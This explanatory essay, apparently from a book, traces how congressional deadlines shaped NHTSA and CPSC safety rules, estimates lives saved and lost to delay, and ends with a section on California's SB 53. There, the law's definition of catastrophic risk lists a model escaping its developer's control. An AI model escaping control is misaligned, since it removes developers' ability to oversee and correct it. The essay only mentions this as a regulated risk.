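Because courts seldom review an agency's failure to write a rule, Congress has sometimes passed laws requiring an agency to issue a specific rule by a set date. Lawyers call such a requirement an action-forcing provision.

Mashaw and Harfst count eight vehicle safety statutes of this kind between 1991 and 2012. Three long ones, passed in 1991, 2000 and 2005, each ordered work on many hazards. The other five mostly protected particular groups, such as small children, short adults and blind pedestrians. The 2000 law followed the recall of more than 14 million Firestone tires and passed without opposition.

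The eight laws set deadlines but did little to help NHTSA meet them. Congress left the 1966 tests and early court review in place, and the deadlines gave NHTSA less time to collect the evidence that courts wanted. NHTSA opposed many of the orders for these reasons.

But a direct order from Congress does protect the resulting rule in court. In 1974 a court struck down parts of NHTSA's labeling rule for retreaded tires and upheld only the two parts that Congress had specifically required, writing that "No administrative procedure test applies to an Act of Congress."

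### Four kinds of order

The weakest kind of order only requires the agency to consider a rule. NHTSA first said in 1973 that it would look at a standard to prevent rollovers, then did nothing until Congress ordered it to resume work in 1991. Three years later it dropped the idea, which fully complied with the order. It said that no single standard could prevent rollovers, and that a standard might eliminate compact SUVs, which were popular but tended to roll over. John Dingell, the Michigan congressman who had blocked earlier auto safety bills, wanted all orders to take this form. He argued that each compulsory rule left NHTSA with less money for other priorities.

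When Congress orders an agency to issue a rule, the agency must issue one but still decides most of its content. In 1998, after early airbags had killed dozens of children, Congress ordered NHTSA to issue a rule on safer airbags by March 1, 2000, and NHTSA issued it ten weeks late. Other deadlines were much weaker. The 2005 law let NHTSA extend nearly all of the law's deadlines without limit, as long as it notified the relevant committees and set a new date. The law also set a 2008 deadline for rules on roof strength and side impacts, although NHTSA had already planned to finish both by 2006.

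Congress can also write the standard into the statute. It did this in 2008 for the brake-shift interlock, which keeps an automatic car in park until the driver presses the brake. There was little left to argue about, since carmakers had agreed in 2006 to install the device and expected to have it in 98 percent of 2009 models. The more ambitious Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act, also passed in 2008, made the toy industry's voluntary standard binding and set limits on lead in children's products.

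A fallback is a requirement that takes effect automatically if the agency doesn't act. The 2008 consumer product law lowered the lead limit in stages, and the last stage, 100 parts per million, would apply from August 2011 unless the CPSC found that a product could not feasibly meet it. The limit took effect on schedule. Under an ordinary deadline, a company that dislikes a rule gains from every month of delay, but a strict fallback gives it a reason to want the agency to finish. None of the vehicle orders that Mashaw and Harfst describe had a fallback, perhaps partly because legislators must be able to write the requirement in advance, which is much harder for a crash test than for a lead limit.

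### Rear-view cameras

In 2002 Greg Gulbransen, a Long Island doctor, was backing his SUV down the driveway when he hit and killed his two-year-old son Cameron, who had run behind it. Gulbransen could not see him in any of the mirrors. Such accidents killed about 210 people a year in the United States, more than half of them under five or 70 or older, according to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Rear Visibility* (2014).

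The Cameron Gulbransen Kids Transportation Safety Act, which became law in February 2008, required the Department of Transportation to issue a rule by February 28, 2011, expanding what drivers must be able to see behind them. Public Citizen's *In re Gulbransen* notes that the department could set a later deadline only if the first one "cannot be met". The department used this clause four times. According to Public Citizen, the department sent a draft final rule to OMB, the White House budget office, in November 2011, and it stayed there for nineteen months. In the Los Angeles Times report *U.S. orders rear cameras for new cars* (2014), a lawyer for the group said the department did not intend to enforce the law until January 2015.

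In September 2013, Gulbransen and another parent who had backed into her child joined several consumer groups in asking a federal appeals court for a writ of mandamus, an order that makes an official carry out a legal duty. They wanted the rule within 90 days. The court scheduled a hearing for April 1, 2014, and the department issued the rule on March 31.

The timing strongly suggests that the hearing hurried the department. The parents could make this argument only because Congress had set a date, but the rule still came three years and a month late. The rule required vehicles to give drivers a view of an area 10 feet wide and 20 feet long behind the vehicle, which in practice meant a camera. All new cars and light trucks had to comply by May 2018, more than ten years after the law. If the department had issued the rule on schedule with the same lead time, the deadline would have been the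 spring of 2015.

Meanwhile, buyers had come to like backup cameras, partly because they help with parking. In 2005 only 5 percent of cars were available with one. By 2014 cameras were standard or optional on 85 percent, and NHTSA expected carmakers to install them in 73 percent of new vehicles by 2018 even without a rule. It estimated that cameras would prevent 58 to 69 deaths a year once every vehicle on the road had one, in about 2054. It attributed only 13 to 15 of these to the rule, because most vehicles would have had cameras anyway.

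That may understate the law's effect. NHTSA conceded that some carmakers could have added cameras because they knew a rule was coming. In an alternative estimate, it assumed that the law and the rulemaking caused half of the recent growth in cameras, which reduced the share due to the market alone to 59 percent. This raised the estimated annual benefits of the law and the rule from $265–$396 million to $398–$595 million. The costs also rose, and they exceeded the benefits in both estimates.

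### When the rule is weaker than the law

The 2000 law ordered a rule by November 1, 2001, requiring new vehicles to warn the driver "when a tire is significantly under inflated". NHTSA had dropped the same idea in 1981 because the devices then available were too expensive or too inaccurate. By 2001 there were two better kinds. A direct system has a pressure sensor in each wheel. An indirect system uses the antilock brakes' wheel-speed sensors to detect a soft tire, which turns faster because its radius is smaller. Because an indirect system compares the wheels with each other, it can miss the problem when two tires on the same side, or all four, lose pressure together. NHTSA found that indirect systems gave a warning in only about half of the cases where a tire was too soft.

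NHTSA planned to accept indirect systems for three years and then require something better. OMB returned the draft in February 2002. It wanted to let carmakers use indirect systems permanently, since this might encourage them to install more antilock brakes. NHTSA replied that no carmaker would spend $240 on brakes to save $53 on a tire monitor. Even so, the final rule in June 2002 did not settle what carmakers would have to install later.

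Public Citizen and two other groups sued and won in the Second Circuit in *Public Citizen, Inc. v. Mineta* (2003). NHTSA argued that "a tire" meant one tire, so a system that missed two or more soft tires could still comply. The court replied that a car with two soft tires obviously has "a tire" that is soft. It also found NHTSA's decision to allow such systems arbitrary because, by the agency's own figures, requiring the better systems would prevent 124 deaths a year instead of 79, for about $10 more per car.

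NHTSA reissued the rule in April 2005 without the weaker option and now expected it to prevent 119 to 121 deaths a year. The carmakers had some reasonable objections, since there was little evidence on how often underinflated tires caused crashes. But they did not sue, and Mashaw and Harfst think this was because they would have been challenging a rule Congress had ordered.

Public Citizen and several tire companies then challenged the new version too. They objected, among other things, that the system could take twenty minutes to warn the driver and that the rule did not cover replacement tires. The D.C. Circuit's *Public Citizen, Inc. v. NHTSA* (2008) dismissed the case without considering these complaints. It held that Public Citizen lacked standing, the personal stake needed to bring a case, because its members' slightly higher risk of a future crash was too speculative an injury. A precise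 order from Congress therefore helps the people it protects only if they have standing to enforce it in court.

### The schedule for infant products

The 2008 consumer product law also gave the CPSC a schedule for setting standards for durable infant products, such as cribs and strollers. The commission had to start work within a year and then finish standards for at least two types of product every six months until it had covered them all.

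Congress also made these rules easier to write. The CPSC could use ordinary notice-and-comment rulemaking, without the findings on costs and alternatives that Congress had required since 1981. It could start from existing text, because Congress required it to adopt the industry's voluntary standard for each product, or a stricter one if that would further reduce the risk of injury.

The first two standards, for bath seats and baby walkers, came out in June 2010. A crib standard that December ended the sale of cribs with a side that slides down, which had trapped and suffocated babies. The law named twelve product categories, and the CPSC should have finished the standards for them by about August 2012. It finished the last one, for safety gates, in July 2020. By then it had issued about two dozen standards, because it split some categories and added others.

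The CPSC missed its schedule by eight years but still averaged more than two standards a year for a decade. The window-cord rule, which needed the full set of findings, took nearly eight years on its own and then failed in court. Congress also created a way to update the infant standards as products change. Since 2011, a standards body's revision to a voluntary standard that the CPSC has adopted becomes binding after 180 days unless the commission rejects it.

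Money and public alarm after the 2007 toy recalls probably helped too. But the vehicle laws also had deadlines, and the schedule for infant products added a lighter burden of proof and a draft to work from.

### The orders of 2021

NHTSA fell further behind after 2012. By 2022 it had finished only a few of the rules ordered from 2012 to 2015, all of them late, according to *NHTSA Facing Implementation Backlog on Mandated Safety Rules*. In a broader official count covering the transportation laws of 2012, 2015 and 2021, 19 of 57 rules were still pending in December 2024. The agency then lost more than a quarter of its staff in 2025.

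One of the late rules requires a reminder when passengers in the back seat haven't fastened their belts. In 2012 Congress ordered NHTSA to start work on the rule and finish it by 2015. NHTSA still had no rule in January 2021, Canis (2021) reported to Congress in *Motor Vehicle Safety*, and it had not had a Senate-confirmed head for four years. It finished the rule in early 2025 and gave carmakers until September 2027 to comply for rear seats. Carmakers asked for more time, and in April 2026 NHTSA extended the deadline to September 2028, according to *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), a review by the law firm Covington. The new deadline is sixteen years after Congress ordered work on the rule.

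In the infrastructure law of November 2021, Congress gave NHTSA two larger orders. The first was to require automatic emergency braking, in which the car brakes by itself when it detects an imminent collision. Congress set no deadline for the rule and let NHTSA choose when carmakers must comply. NHTSA issued the rule in May 2024 and gave most manufacturers until September 2029. Cars would have to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles an hour and detect pedestrians in daylight and in the dark. NHTSA expected the rule to save at least 360 lives a year.

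Carrier Management (2024) reported that David Harkey, who heads the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, welcomed the rule but called the five-year wait unnecessary. The carmakers thought the rule was too demanding and petitioned NHTSA to reconsider it. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) clarified the requirements for warning signals, corrected an error in one pedestrian test and refused most of the other requests. According to Harris, Cheatum and Brown's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (2026), the carmakers' trade association sued on January 17, 2025, three days before Donald Trump took office. In February the new administration asked the court to pause the case while it reviewed the rule, and nobody objected. In March 2026 the administration told the court that it planned to give manufacturers two more years.

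In November 2026, NHTSA moved to delay the automatic emergency braking requirement until September 2031, almost ten years after the law. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected" (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*). Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a group that lobbies for stricter rules, called the delay unnecessary. It found the delay especially confusing because NHTSA's parent department was speeding up the approval of self-driving cars, which also rely on automatic braking. Morrison's explanation may be partly right, since braking for a pedestrian at night is difficult. But the law left the compliance date to NHTSA, so a later administration could propose to move it without asking Congress.

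The second order was for technology that detects a drunk or otherwise impaired driver and stops or limits the car. This one had a deadline, November 15, 2024. In January 2024 NHTSA published an advance notice, an early step in which an agency asks for information, but it had not proposed a rule when the deadline passed. The law allows an extension of up to three years if no standard can yet meet the tests of the 1966 Act, and requires yearly reports to Congress in the meantime.

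This delay has technical causes. The system has to work without the driver doing anything, and it must almost never stop a sober driver. Americans make hundreds of millions of car trips a day, so a device that wrongly blocked one trip in 10,000 would strand tens of thousands of people daily. NHTSA has good reason to fear that those people would complain to Congress, as drivers did about the ignition interlock.

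| Rule | Ordered | Rule due | Rule issued | Early or late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer airbags | 1998 | March 2000 | May 2000 | 10 weeks late |
| Tire-pressure warnings | 2000 | November 2001 | June 2002, reissued April 2005 | 7 months late, or 3 years 5 months for the lawful version |
| Safer window switches | 2005 | April 2007 | April 2006 | 1 year early |
| Side-impact protection | 2005 | July 2008 | September 2007 | 10 months early |
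| Rear visibility | 2008 | February 2011 | March 2014 | 3 years 1 month late |
| Rear seat-belt reminders | 2012 | 2015 | Early 2025 | About 9 years late |
| Automatic emergency braking | 2021 | No date | May 2024 | – |
| Impaired-driving technology | 2021 | November 2024 | None by the deadline | Late |

The emergency braking order had no deadline but produced a rule in two and a half years, while the order with a deadline in the same law did not. Emergency braking was the more mature technology, which probably mattered more than whether the order had a deadline.

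Every pending rule also faces a newer obstacle. Covington reports that a January 2025 executive order requires agencies to take ten deregulatory actions for each new regulation. In June 2026 NHTSA published fourteen rules removing obsolete text from its standards, which would be enough to offset only one new regulation.

### Do deadlines produce the wrong rules?

NHTSA complained that Congress chose the wrong hazards. Jeffrey Runge, who ran the agency, told a House subcommittee in 2005 that it had to give lower priority to expensive proposals with little effect on the death toll. The camera rule fits that description, since it cost between $15.9 million and $26.3 million for each life saved, and NHTSA normally valued a life at $6.1 million. The agency defended the rule partly on grounds that are hard to price, such as the grief of parents who run over their own children.

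Power windows support Runge's argument better. NHTSA had already required switches that a child could not easily press by accident, but the Gulbransen Act required it to consider windows that reverse when they hit something. Its staff searched death certificates and emergency-room data and found about six deaths a year, most of them from the accidental presses that the earlier rules addressed. NHTSA then proposed to require reversal only on windows that close at a single touch. Nearly all of those windows already reversed, so NHTSA estimated both the costs and the benefits at zero. Representative Jan Schakowsky said she would have thought it embarrassing to put that in writing. NHTSA abandoned the proposal in 2011, after thousands of hours of staff work.

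However, this complaint holds only if NHTSA would otherwise have spent the time on something more useful. Without orders from Congress, it had not updated its standards for roof strength or door locks in more than thirty years. Congress also ordered the rule on electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a car from skidding. That rule had by far the largest estimated benefits of any in that period. So although some orders wasted NHTSA's time, others made it deal with major hazards.

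Mashaw and Harfst object that the orders mostly produced rules requiring what carmakers were already doing. NHTSA finished the stability control rule in seven months, and 98 percent of existing systems met it. Manufacturers had planned to put the technology in 71 percent of new vehicles by 2011, and on past trends would have reached all of them by about 2015. The two rules in the table that came out early were similarly undemanding. Carmakers had promised better side-impact protection in 2003, before Congress or NHTSA asked for it.

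Deadlines probably encourage this, because an agency in a hurry will choose technology it can already test. But they are not the only cause. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Agile Regulation for Auto Safety and Innovation* (2022) argues that any detailed safety standard needs fairly mature technology, whose performance a laboratory can measure. It cites the electric vehicle standard, which NHTSA began in 1991 and did not issue until 2010.

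Emergency braking is the clearest exception so far. Harkey's institute had found that existing systems often failed to detect pedestrians in the dark, and NHTSA required carmakers to do better. The carmakers sued, and NHTSA proposed giving them two more years to comply before any court had ruled. This suggests that an order from Congress works well for a rule that costs the industry little, but that a more demanding rule also needs a compliance date the agency can't move.

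Existing practice can also come from abroad. After a court threw out NHTSA's truck-braking standard in 1978 for lack of evidence from the road, one American manufacturer's output of antilock brakes for heavy vehicles fell from about 180,000 units a year to 500. European and Australian companies kept making them. By 1991 Europe had 1.5 million in use, and NHTSA could tell Congress that the brakes were generally reliable. Congress ordered the agency to try again, and in 1995 NHTSA required antilock brakes on American trucks, modeling its rule on a European directive.

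## What slow implementation cost, and how far the laws still worked

Seventeen years passed between the court decision against NHTSA's first truck-braking standard and its second, and some people presumably died in crashes that antilock brakes would have prevented. Such losses are the basis for saying that weak implementation diluted the victories of 1966 and 1972. Testing that claim requires comparing the actual record with prompt implementation, to estimate the harm from delay, and with no law at all, to estimate what the laws still achieved. Nobody can observe either alternative, so every estimate depends partly on a guess about what carmakers and drivers would have done.

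### Lives saved since 1960

Kahane (2004), in *Lives Saved by the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards*, a NHTSA study, estimated that vehicle safety technology saved 328,551 lives in the United States from 1960 to 2002. He started from the agency's records of people who had died in crashes and calculated how many more would have died without the technology. For example, if 381 belted drivers died in frontal collisions in 1999 cars, about 510 would have died without airbags, which earlier NHTSA research had found cut such deaths by 25.3 percent. Seat belts cut deaths by 42 percent, so without them as well, 879 would have died. If the cars had also had the rigid steering columns of 1960, 1,000 would have died. The three technologies together therefore saved 619 drivers.

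The number of lives saved each year grew from 115 in 1960 to 24,561 in 2002. In 2002, seat belts saved 14,570 lives, energy-absorbing steering columns saved 2,657, and airbags saved 2,473.

Most of the lives saved came from rules that NHTSA began by 1974. Mashaw and Harfst calculate from Kahane's tables that Standard 208, which covers both belts and airbags, accounts for 73 percent of the lives saved in 2002 by technologies tied to standards. Six other standards, all from the early 1970s or before, bring the share to 97.5 percent. NHTSA could link only ten of its 43 active standards for cars and light trucks to any lives saved. Kahane left out some newer equipment, such as side airbags, because there was too little crash data to evaluate it. But if NHTSA had kept up its early pace, it would surely have been able to link more standards to lives saved by 2002.

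Later standards eventually saved lives too. *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane, 2015) raised the total to 613,501 lives saved through 2012. Electronic stability control, which Congress ordered in 2005, saved 1,362 lives in 2012, when only about a fifth of the vehicles on the road had it.

The latest count, in *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024), is higher still, at more than 860,000 lives saved from 1968 to 2019, including 40,099 in 2019 alone. The paper estimates that the equipment, and the extra fuel needed to carry its weight, cost about $1 trillion over that period. It values the benefits at $17.3 trillion, or $3.7 trillion counting only avoided economic losses such as medical bills and missed work. The early standards cost especially little per life saved. NHTSA's summary *Cost per Life Saved by the Federal Motor Vehicle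 Safety Standards* gives a figure of $544,000 for 2002, whereas the later rule on rear-view cameras cost at least $15.9 million per life.

### How much credit the law deserves

These totals include equipment that carmakers would have installed without a law. Kahane compared real vehicles with imaginary ones that still had 1960 technology and whose occupants never buckled up. Mashaw and Harfst find that baseline implausible, since carmakers were unlikely to have gone forty years without improving their technology. All eighteen life-saving technologies that Kahane linked to standards for passenger cars appeared in some cars before NHTSA required them. Fourteen were already in at least half of new cars when the requirement took effect.

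This is a good objection to the totals, but it doesn't show that the standards achieved little. Mashaw and Harfst themselves note that nine of the fourteen technologies came from NHTSA's first set of standards, which Congress had told the agency to base on existing ones. Congress wanted every buyer to get what the better cars already had. If half of new cars have a stronger door lock, a standard can still save people in the other half.

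Simons and colleagues tried to separate the two kinds of savings. For each standard, they looked up the share of new vehicles that had the equipment just before NHTSA proposed the rule. They treated that share as voluntary in all later years and credited the standard with any increase. If 30 percent of new cars had a device before the proposal and all new cars had it two years later, the standard got credit for the devices in the other 70 percent. By this method, the standards saved 552,174 lives, or 64 percent of the total. NHTSA's press release about the research, *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, nonetheless credits the standards with all 860,000.

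Even the 64 percent is probably too high, because voluntary installation would have kept growing after the proposal. On past trends, stability control would have reached all new vehicles by about 2015 without a rule, yet this method still credits the standard for it in 2019. NHTSA used a stricter method for rear-view cameras, which allowed for further growth in voluntary installation.

Treating early equipment as voluntary can also understate the law's effect, because carmakers often install equipment when they expect a rule, as General Motors planned to do with airbags in 1970. Simons and colleagues count equipment introduced in 1967 as voluntary, although Congress had passed the safety act in 1966 and carmakers knew that standards were coming. The number of lives the standards saved is therefore uncertain, but it is very unlikely to be small. Even if the standards deserve credit for only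 a third of the 552,174 lives, they saved about 184,000 people.

Carmakers also responded to pressure that had no legal force. According to IIHS's *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program*, improvements that manufacturers made in response to the institute's crash tests saved 48,352 lives from 1999 to 2024. The institute was evaluating its own program, but the figure suggests that publishing test results can protect people even when the regulator is slow, and that carmakers could have met stricter standards than NHTSA's.

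### Two ways to read the falling death rate

Between 1960 and 2002, the death rate for car and light-truck occupants fell from 4.61 to 1.25 per 100 million miles of travel. Mashaw and Harfst report NHTSA's estimate that the rate would have fallen to 2.18 even without the technologies in the 2004 study. They conclude that nearly three-quarters of the decline did not depend on those technologies.

The arithmetic is correct, but vehicle technology's share of the decline depends on which cause one subtracts first. Deaths per 100 million miles fell by 3.36, from 4.61 in 1960 to 1.25 in 2002. Without vehicle technology, the 2002 rate would have been 2.18. The drop from 4.61 to 2.18 accounts for 72 percent of the decline, which leaves 28 percent for technology. But technology cut the 2002 rate by 43 percent, and applying the same cut to the 1960 rate first would lower it by almost two deaths, or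 59 percent of the decline. Neither order is more correct, because the effects multiply. When safer roads reduce the number of crashes, there are fewer deaths for seat belts to prevent.

Kahane avoided this problem in 2015 by reporting each cause as a percentage reduction in risk. Between 1960 and 2012 the occupant death rate fell by 81 percent. Vehicle technology, including greater use of belts, reduced the risk by 56 percent. Everything else, including better roads and emergency care, less drunk driving, and a smaller share of young drivers, reduced it by 57 percent.

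The two reductions came at different times. Much of the reduction from other causes came between 1965 and 1975, when the interstate highways were spreading and many baby boomers were growing out of their most dangerous driving years. From 1983 to 2012, the risk due to vehicles roughly halved, while the risk from everything else fell by only about a sixth. So the early drop in the death rate owed relatively little to the 1966 act, while the later drop owed much more to safer cars and increased seat belt use.

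### An estimate of what the airbag delay cost

If a delay postpones the spread of a safety device without otherwise changing it, the number of lives lost equals the years of delay times the number of lives the device would save each year once every car has it. For example, suppose a device will eventually save 1,000 people a year, and owners replace a tenth of all cars each year. The device saves 100 people in its first year, 200 in its second, and 1,000 from its tenth year on. If the rule comes a year late, 100 fewer people survive in each of the first ten years, or 1,000 in total. The total would be the same if owners replaced their cars faster or slower.

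Ten years is a reasonable estimate of the delay for airbags. Brock Adams's 1977 rule would have required passive restraints in all new cars by September 1983, but most new vehicles didn't have airbags until about 1993 or 1994. Multiplying ten years by the 2,473 lives that airbags saved in 2002 gives about 24,700 deaths from the delay.

It is uncertain how many lives airbags save each year. Kahane's estimate had risen only to 2,930 by 2012, when more than 90 percent of vehicles on the road had airbags. Scaling up his 2002 estimate, when only 63 percent had them, would give about 3,900 for every vehicle. The 2012 estimate was lower because people were driving less and other improvements were preventing some of the deaths that airbags would have prevented. NHTSA's official figures, which count lives saved more narrowly, are 2,248 for 2002 and 2,213 for 2012.

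The formula also treats the yearly saving as constant. This is fairly reasonable, since between 29,000 and 35,000 occupants died every year from 1983 to 2002. However, fewer than 15 percent of people wore belts in 1983, and airbags help unbelted people more. Leonard Evans, a traffic safety researcher, estimated in 1991 that an airbag alone cut the risk of death by 17 percent, while adding one to a lap and shoulder belt raised the reduction only from 41 to 46 percent. Airbags might therefore have saved more people per car in the 1980s than they did later.

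The most important assumption is that a prompt rule would have put airbags in cars. But by 1981, carmakers were planning to meet Adams's rule almost entirely with automatic belts. If the Reagan administration had enforced it, buyers would mostly have received detachable belts, which would have saved some lives but hardly any of the 24,700 in this estimate. The estimate therefore measures the lives lost for lack of a rule that specifically required airbags. Congress did not pass such a requirement until 1991.

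| Assumption | Years of delay | Lives saved per year | Lives lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic estimate | 10 | 2,473 | 24,700 |
| NHTSA's official saving for 2012 | 10 | 2,213 | 22,100 |
| Kahane's saving for 2012 | 10 | 2,930 | 29,300 |
| 2002 saving scaled up to all vehicles | 10 | 3,925 | 39,300 |
| Delay from the 1981 repeal and its replacement only | 6 | 2,473 | 14,800 |
| All delay due to presidents' appointees | 13 | 2,473 | 32,100 |
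| Airbags in only 60 percent of cars, as NHTSA expected in 1977 | 10 | 1,484 | 14,800 |
| NHTSA's 1977 forecast for passive restraints | 10 | 12,000 | 120,000 |

The forecast in the last row appears in Justice White's 1983 opinion on the repeal. It was almost five times the number of lives airbags saved in 2002, partly because it also covered automatic belts and assumed that few people would wear ordinary ones. Anyone who used it in the early 1980s to estimate how many deaths delay was causing would have greatly overstated the number, though in good faith. Mashaw and Harfst are more cautious and write only that deferring to the industry's timetable on airbags "may well have cost lives."

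A range of 15,000 to 40,000 deaths from the delay seems fair if prompt implementation means an airbag rule. The basic estimate is less than 5 percent of the 552,174 lives that Simons and colleagues credit the standards with saving, so on this evidence the deaths from the delay were fairly few compared with the lives the law saved. The estimate still equals about nine months of vehicle occupant deaths in the early 1980s.

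Most of NHTSA's other delays led to far fewer deaths, because the equipment saves fewer people. The lawful version of the tire-pressure rule came three years and five months late and saves about 120 lives a year, which works out to roughly 400 deaths. The rule for rear-view cameras was delayed by about three years, and NHTSA estimates that the cameras save 13 to 15 lives a year, which works out to 40 to 46 deaths. NHTSA's proposal to postpone automatic emergency braking by two years could lead to about 720 deaths, based on the agency's minimum estimate of 360 lives saved a year. The number would be lower if carmakers install good systems before they have to.

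The method cannot estimate how many people died because NHTSA never issued certain standards, such as the abandoned rule on softer bumpers to protect pedestrians. According to NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), 39,254 people died on US roads in 2024, including pedestrians and motorcyclists. Nobody knows how many of them a more ambitious agency would have saved. The missing standards could well have led to more deaths than the late ones did.

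### People killed by early airbags

An airbag has to inflate within a few hundredths of a second, and it can kill someone who is too close when it does. NHTSA investigated 290 such deaths between 1989 and 2003: 184 children, 93 drivers and 13 adult passengers. Many of the children were not properly belted and slid toward the dashboard when the driver braked before the crash. Three-quarters of the drivers were women, who typically sat close to the wheel.

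Hollowell, a former NHTSA research director, says the agency took some immediate measures and then worked with carmakers, insurers and safety groups on a longer-term solution. That work led to the May 2000 rule on advanced airbags, which switch off for a small child or inflate less dangerously. NHTSA estimates that airbags had saved 28,244 people by the start of 2009 and killed at least 320, a ratio of nearly 90 to one. The benefits and harms were unfairly distributed, since most of the people airbags killed were children and nearly all of those they saved were teenagers and adults.

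A prompt rule that put the same airbags in cars ten years earlier would also have caused deaths, so these deaths reduce the estimated toll of the delay only if an early launch would have killed more people than the actual one did. It might have, because a 1979 survey found that only 2 percent of children aged one to four were riding restrained. General Motors' trial fleet of about 11,300 cars in the 1970s had two airbag deaths, an unbelted driver and an unbelted child. Yet even ten times the 184 child deaths would be 1,840, far fewer than 24,700.

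The political risk may have been greater. Congress had banned the ignition interlock in 1974 merely because it annoyed people. If airbags had killed dozens of children in 1984, Congress might have banned them too, and more people would have died than did under the delay.

### Belt laws as an offset to the delay

The largest jump in Kahane's figures came when states began to require people to wear seat belts. The number of lives saved each year rose from 4,835 in 1984 to 11,265 in 1988. NHTSA had required cars to have belts since 1968, but for most of that time most people did not wear them. The gain of about 6,400 lives a year was more than twice the number airbags saved in 2002.

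The airbag delay may have contributed to this, because the escape clause in Elizabeth Dole's 1984 rule gave carmakers a reason to lobby for belt laws. If that lobbying brought the laws into force even two years sooner nationwide, it could have saved roughly 13,000 people, about half the basic estimate of deaths from the delay.

This is a weak defense of the delay, though, because it explains at most the years after 1984, and states could have passed belt laws while cars were getting airbags. The more useful lesson is that a standard can put the right equipment in every car and still save few people until another law gets people to use it.

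### Do safer cars make people drive worse?

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) that drivers take more risks in safer cars because a crash is less likely to hurt them, an effect economists call risk compensation. He used trends from before the standards to predict later death rates, and concluded that regulation had not reduced highway deaths. He found that fewer occupants died, but more pedestrians did, and there were more nonfatal crashes.

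Kahane's method cannot detect whether safer cars led people to drive more dangerously. He took the crashes that occurred and asked who would have died in an older car, so he assumed the same crashes would have happened anyway. If airbags led some people to drive faster, he counted the lives airbags saved in the extra crashes but did not subtract the deaths those crashes caused.

His 2015 figures do provide a rough test, because driver behavior is part of "everything else". If drivers had completely canceled out the vehicle improvements of 1983 to 2012, the risk from everything else would have roughly doubled. Instead it fell slightly. Safer roads and less drunk driving could have hidden some reckless driving, but their effect would have had to be enormous to hide a doubling of risk. However, this test covers only people inside vehicles, and Peltzman's most troubling claim was about pedestrians.

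Alma Cohen and Liran Einav tested the idea directly in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003). Using data on belt use in every state, they found no significant evidence that wearing belts made people drive more carelessly, but they also found that belts saved significantly fewer lives than NHTSA assumed. Belts account for more than half of the lives Kahane counts as saved in 2002, so his totals may be too high even if risk compensation is small.

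### Consumer products

No one has produced a comparable total for the CPSC. The best evidence comes from studies of single products, and some of it is encouraging.

The CPSC requires child-resistant packaging under a 1970 law on household poisons. In *The Safety Effects of Child-Resistant Packaging for Oral Prescription Drugs* (1996), CPSC economist Gregory Rodgers estimated that the packaging had prevented about 460 deaths of children under five from 1974 to 1992, a reduction of up to 45 percent. Smith, Greene and Singh (2002) credited the CPSC's standard for child-resistant cigarette lighters with preventing about 100 deaths in 1998.

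The economist Kip Viscusi, however, found no clear reduction in aspirin poisonings from safety caps. In *The Lulling Effect* (1984), he suggested that parents had become more careless with medicines because they trusted the caps. This is Peltzman's argument applied to safety caps. Rodgers studied prescription drugs over a longer period, so Rodgers and Viscusi could both be right about the products they studied.

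Baby walkers show how hard it is to credit a particular rule with reducing injuries. Sims and colleagues (2018, *Pediatrics*) estimated that walker injuries treated in US emergency rooms fell from 20,650 in 1990 to 3,201 in 2003. The CPSC did not issue its binding standard until 2010, so most of the decline came earlier, during a period when the industry adopted a voluntary standard and pediatricians urged parents not to buy walkers. Injuries averaged 23 percent lower in the four years after the binding rule than in the four years before.

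The evidence is thinner than for cars mainly because the data are worse. NHTSA has recorded every fatal crash since 1975, along with the model and year of each vehicle, and it knows roughly how many miles Americans drive. The CPSC relies heavily on a sample of hospital emergency rooms, whose records often don't identify the exact product. It usually doesn't know how many units of a product are in use or for how many hours. A single product may also kill only a few people a year, so it can be hard to tell whether a drop in deaths came from a rule or from chance.

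NHTSA also put more effort than the CPSC into finding out whether its rules worked. By 2015 it had published 82 evaluations of its standards and related technologies. The CPSC has struggled even to verify its own performance measures.

For example, the formula for delay is hard to apply to the window-cord rule. It requires the number of children the rule would have saved each year, but in most of the reported cases the CPSC could not tell whether the blind was a custom model.

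## Who enforces the new AI safety laws, and with what resources

The CPSC often lacked the data to say which window blinds were dangerous, and NHTSA did not record every fatal crash until nine years after the 1966 Act. The first AI safety laws start by requiring the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents to the government. They mostly let each company decide how safe its models have to be.

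Frontier developers are companies that train AI models using more computing power than a threshold set in a statute. The laws that matter most to them are California's SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and the European Union's AI Act. The United States has no equivalent federal law.

### California's SB 53

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It was the first US law to regulate frontier developers, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's client alert *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*.

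SB 53 covers companies that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. Most of its duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

A large developer must publish a safety framework explaining how the company decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it will do to reduce that risk, and how it protects the model from theft. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The risk counts only if the model would contribute in one of a few listed ways, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control.

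The statute doesn't set a level of acceptable risk, and no official approves the framework. But a company must follow the framework it publishes, and the state can fine it for failing to. A company can therefore comply more easily, and with less legal risk, by promising little.

Three state bodies share the work. Developers normally have 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services (OES), which is better known for handling wildfires and earthquakes. If somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers also send OES regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

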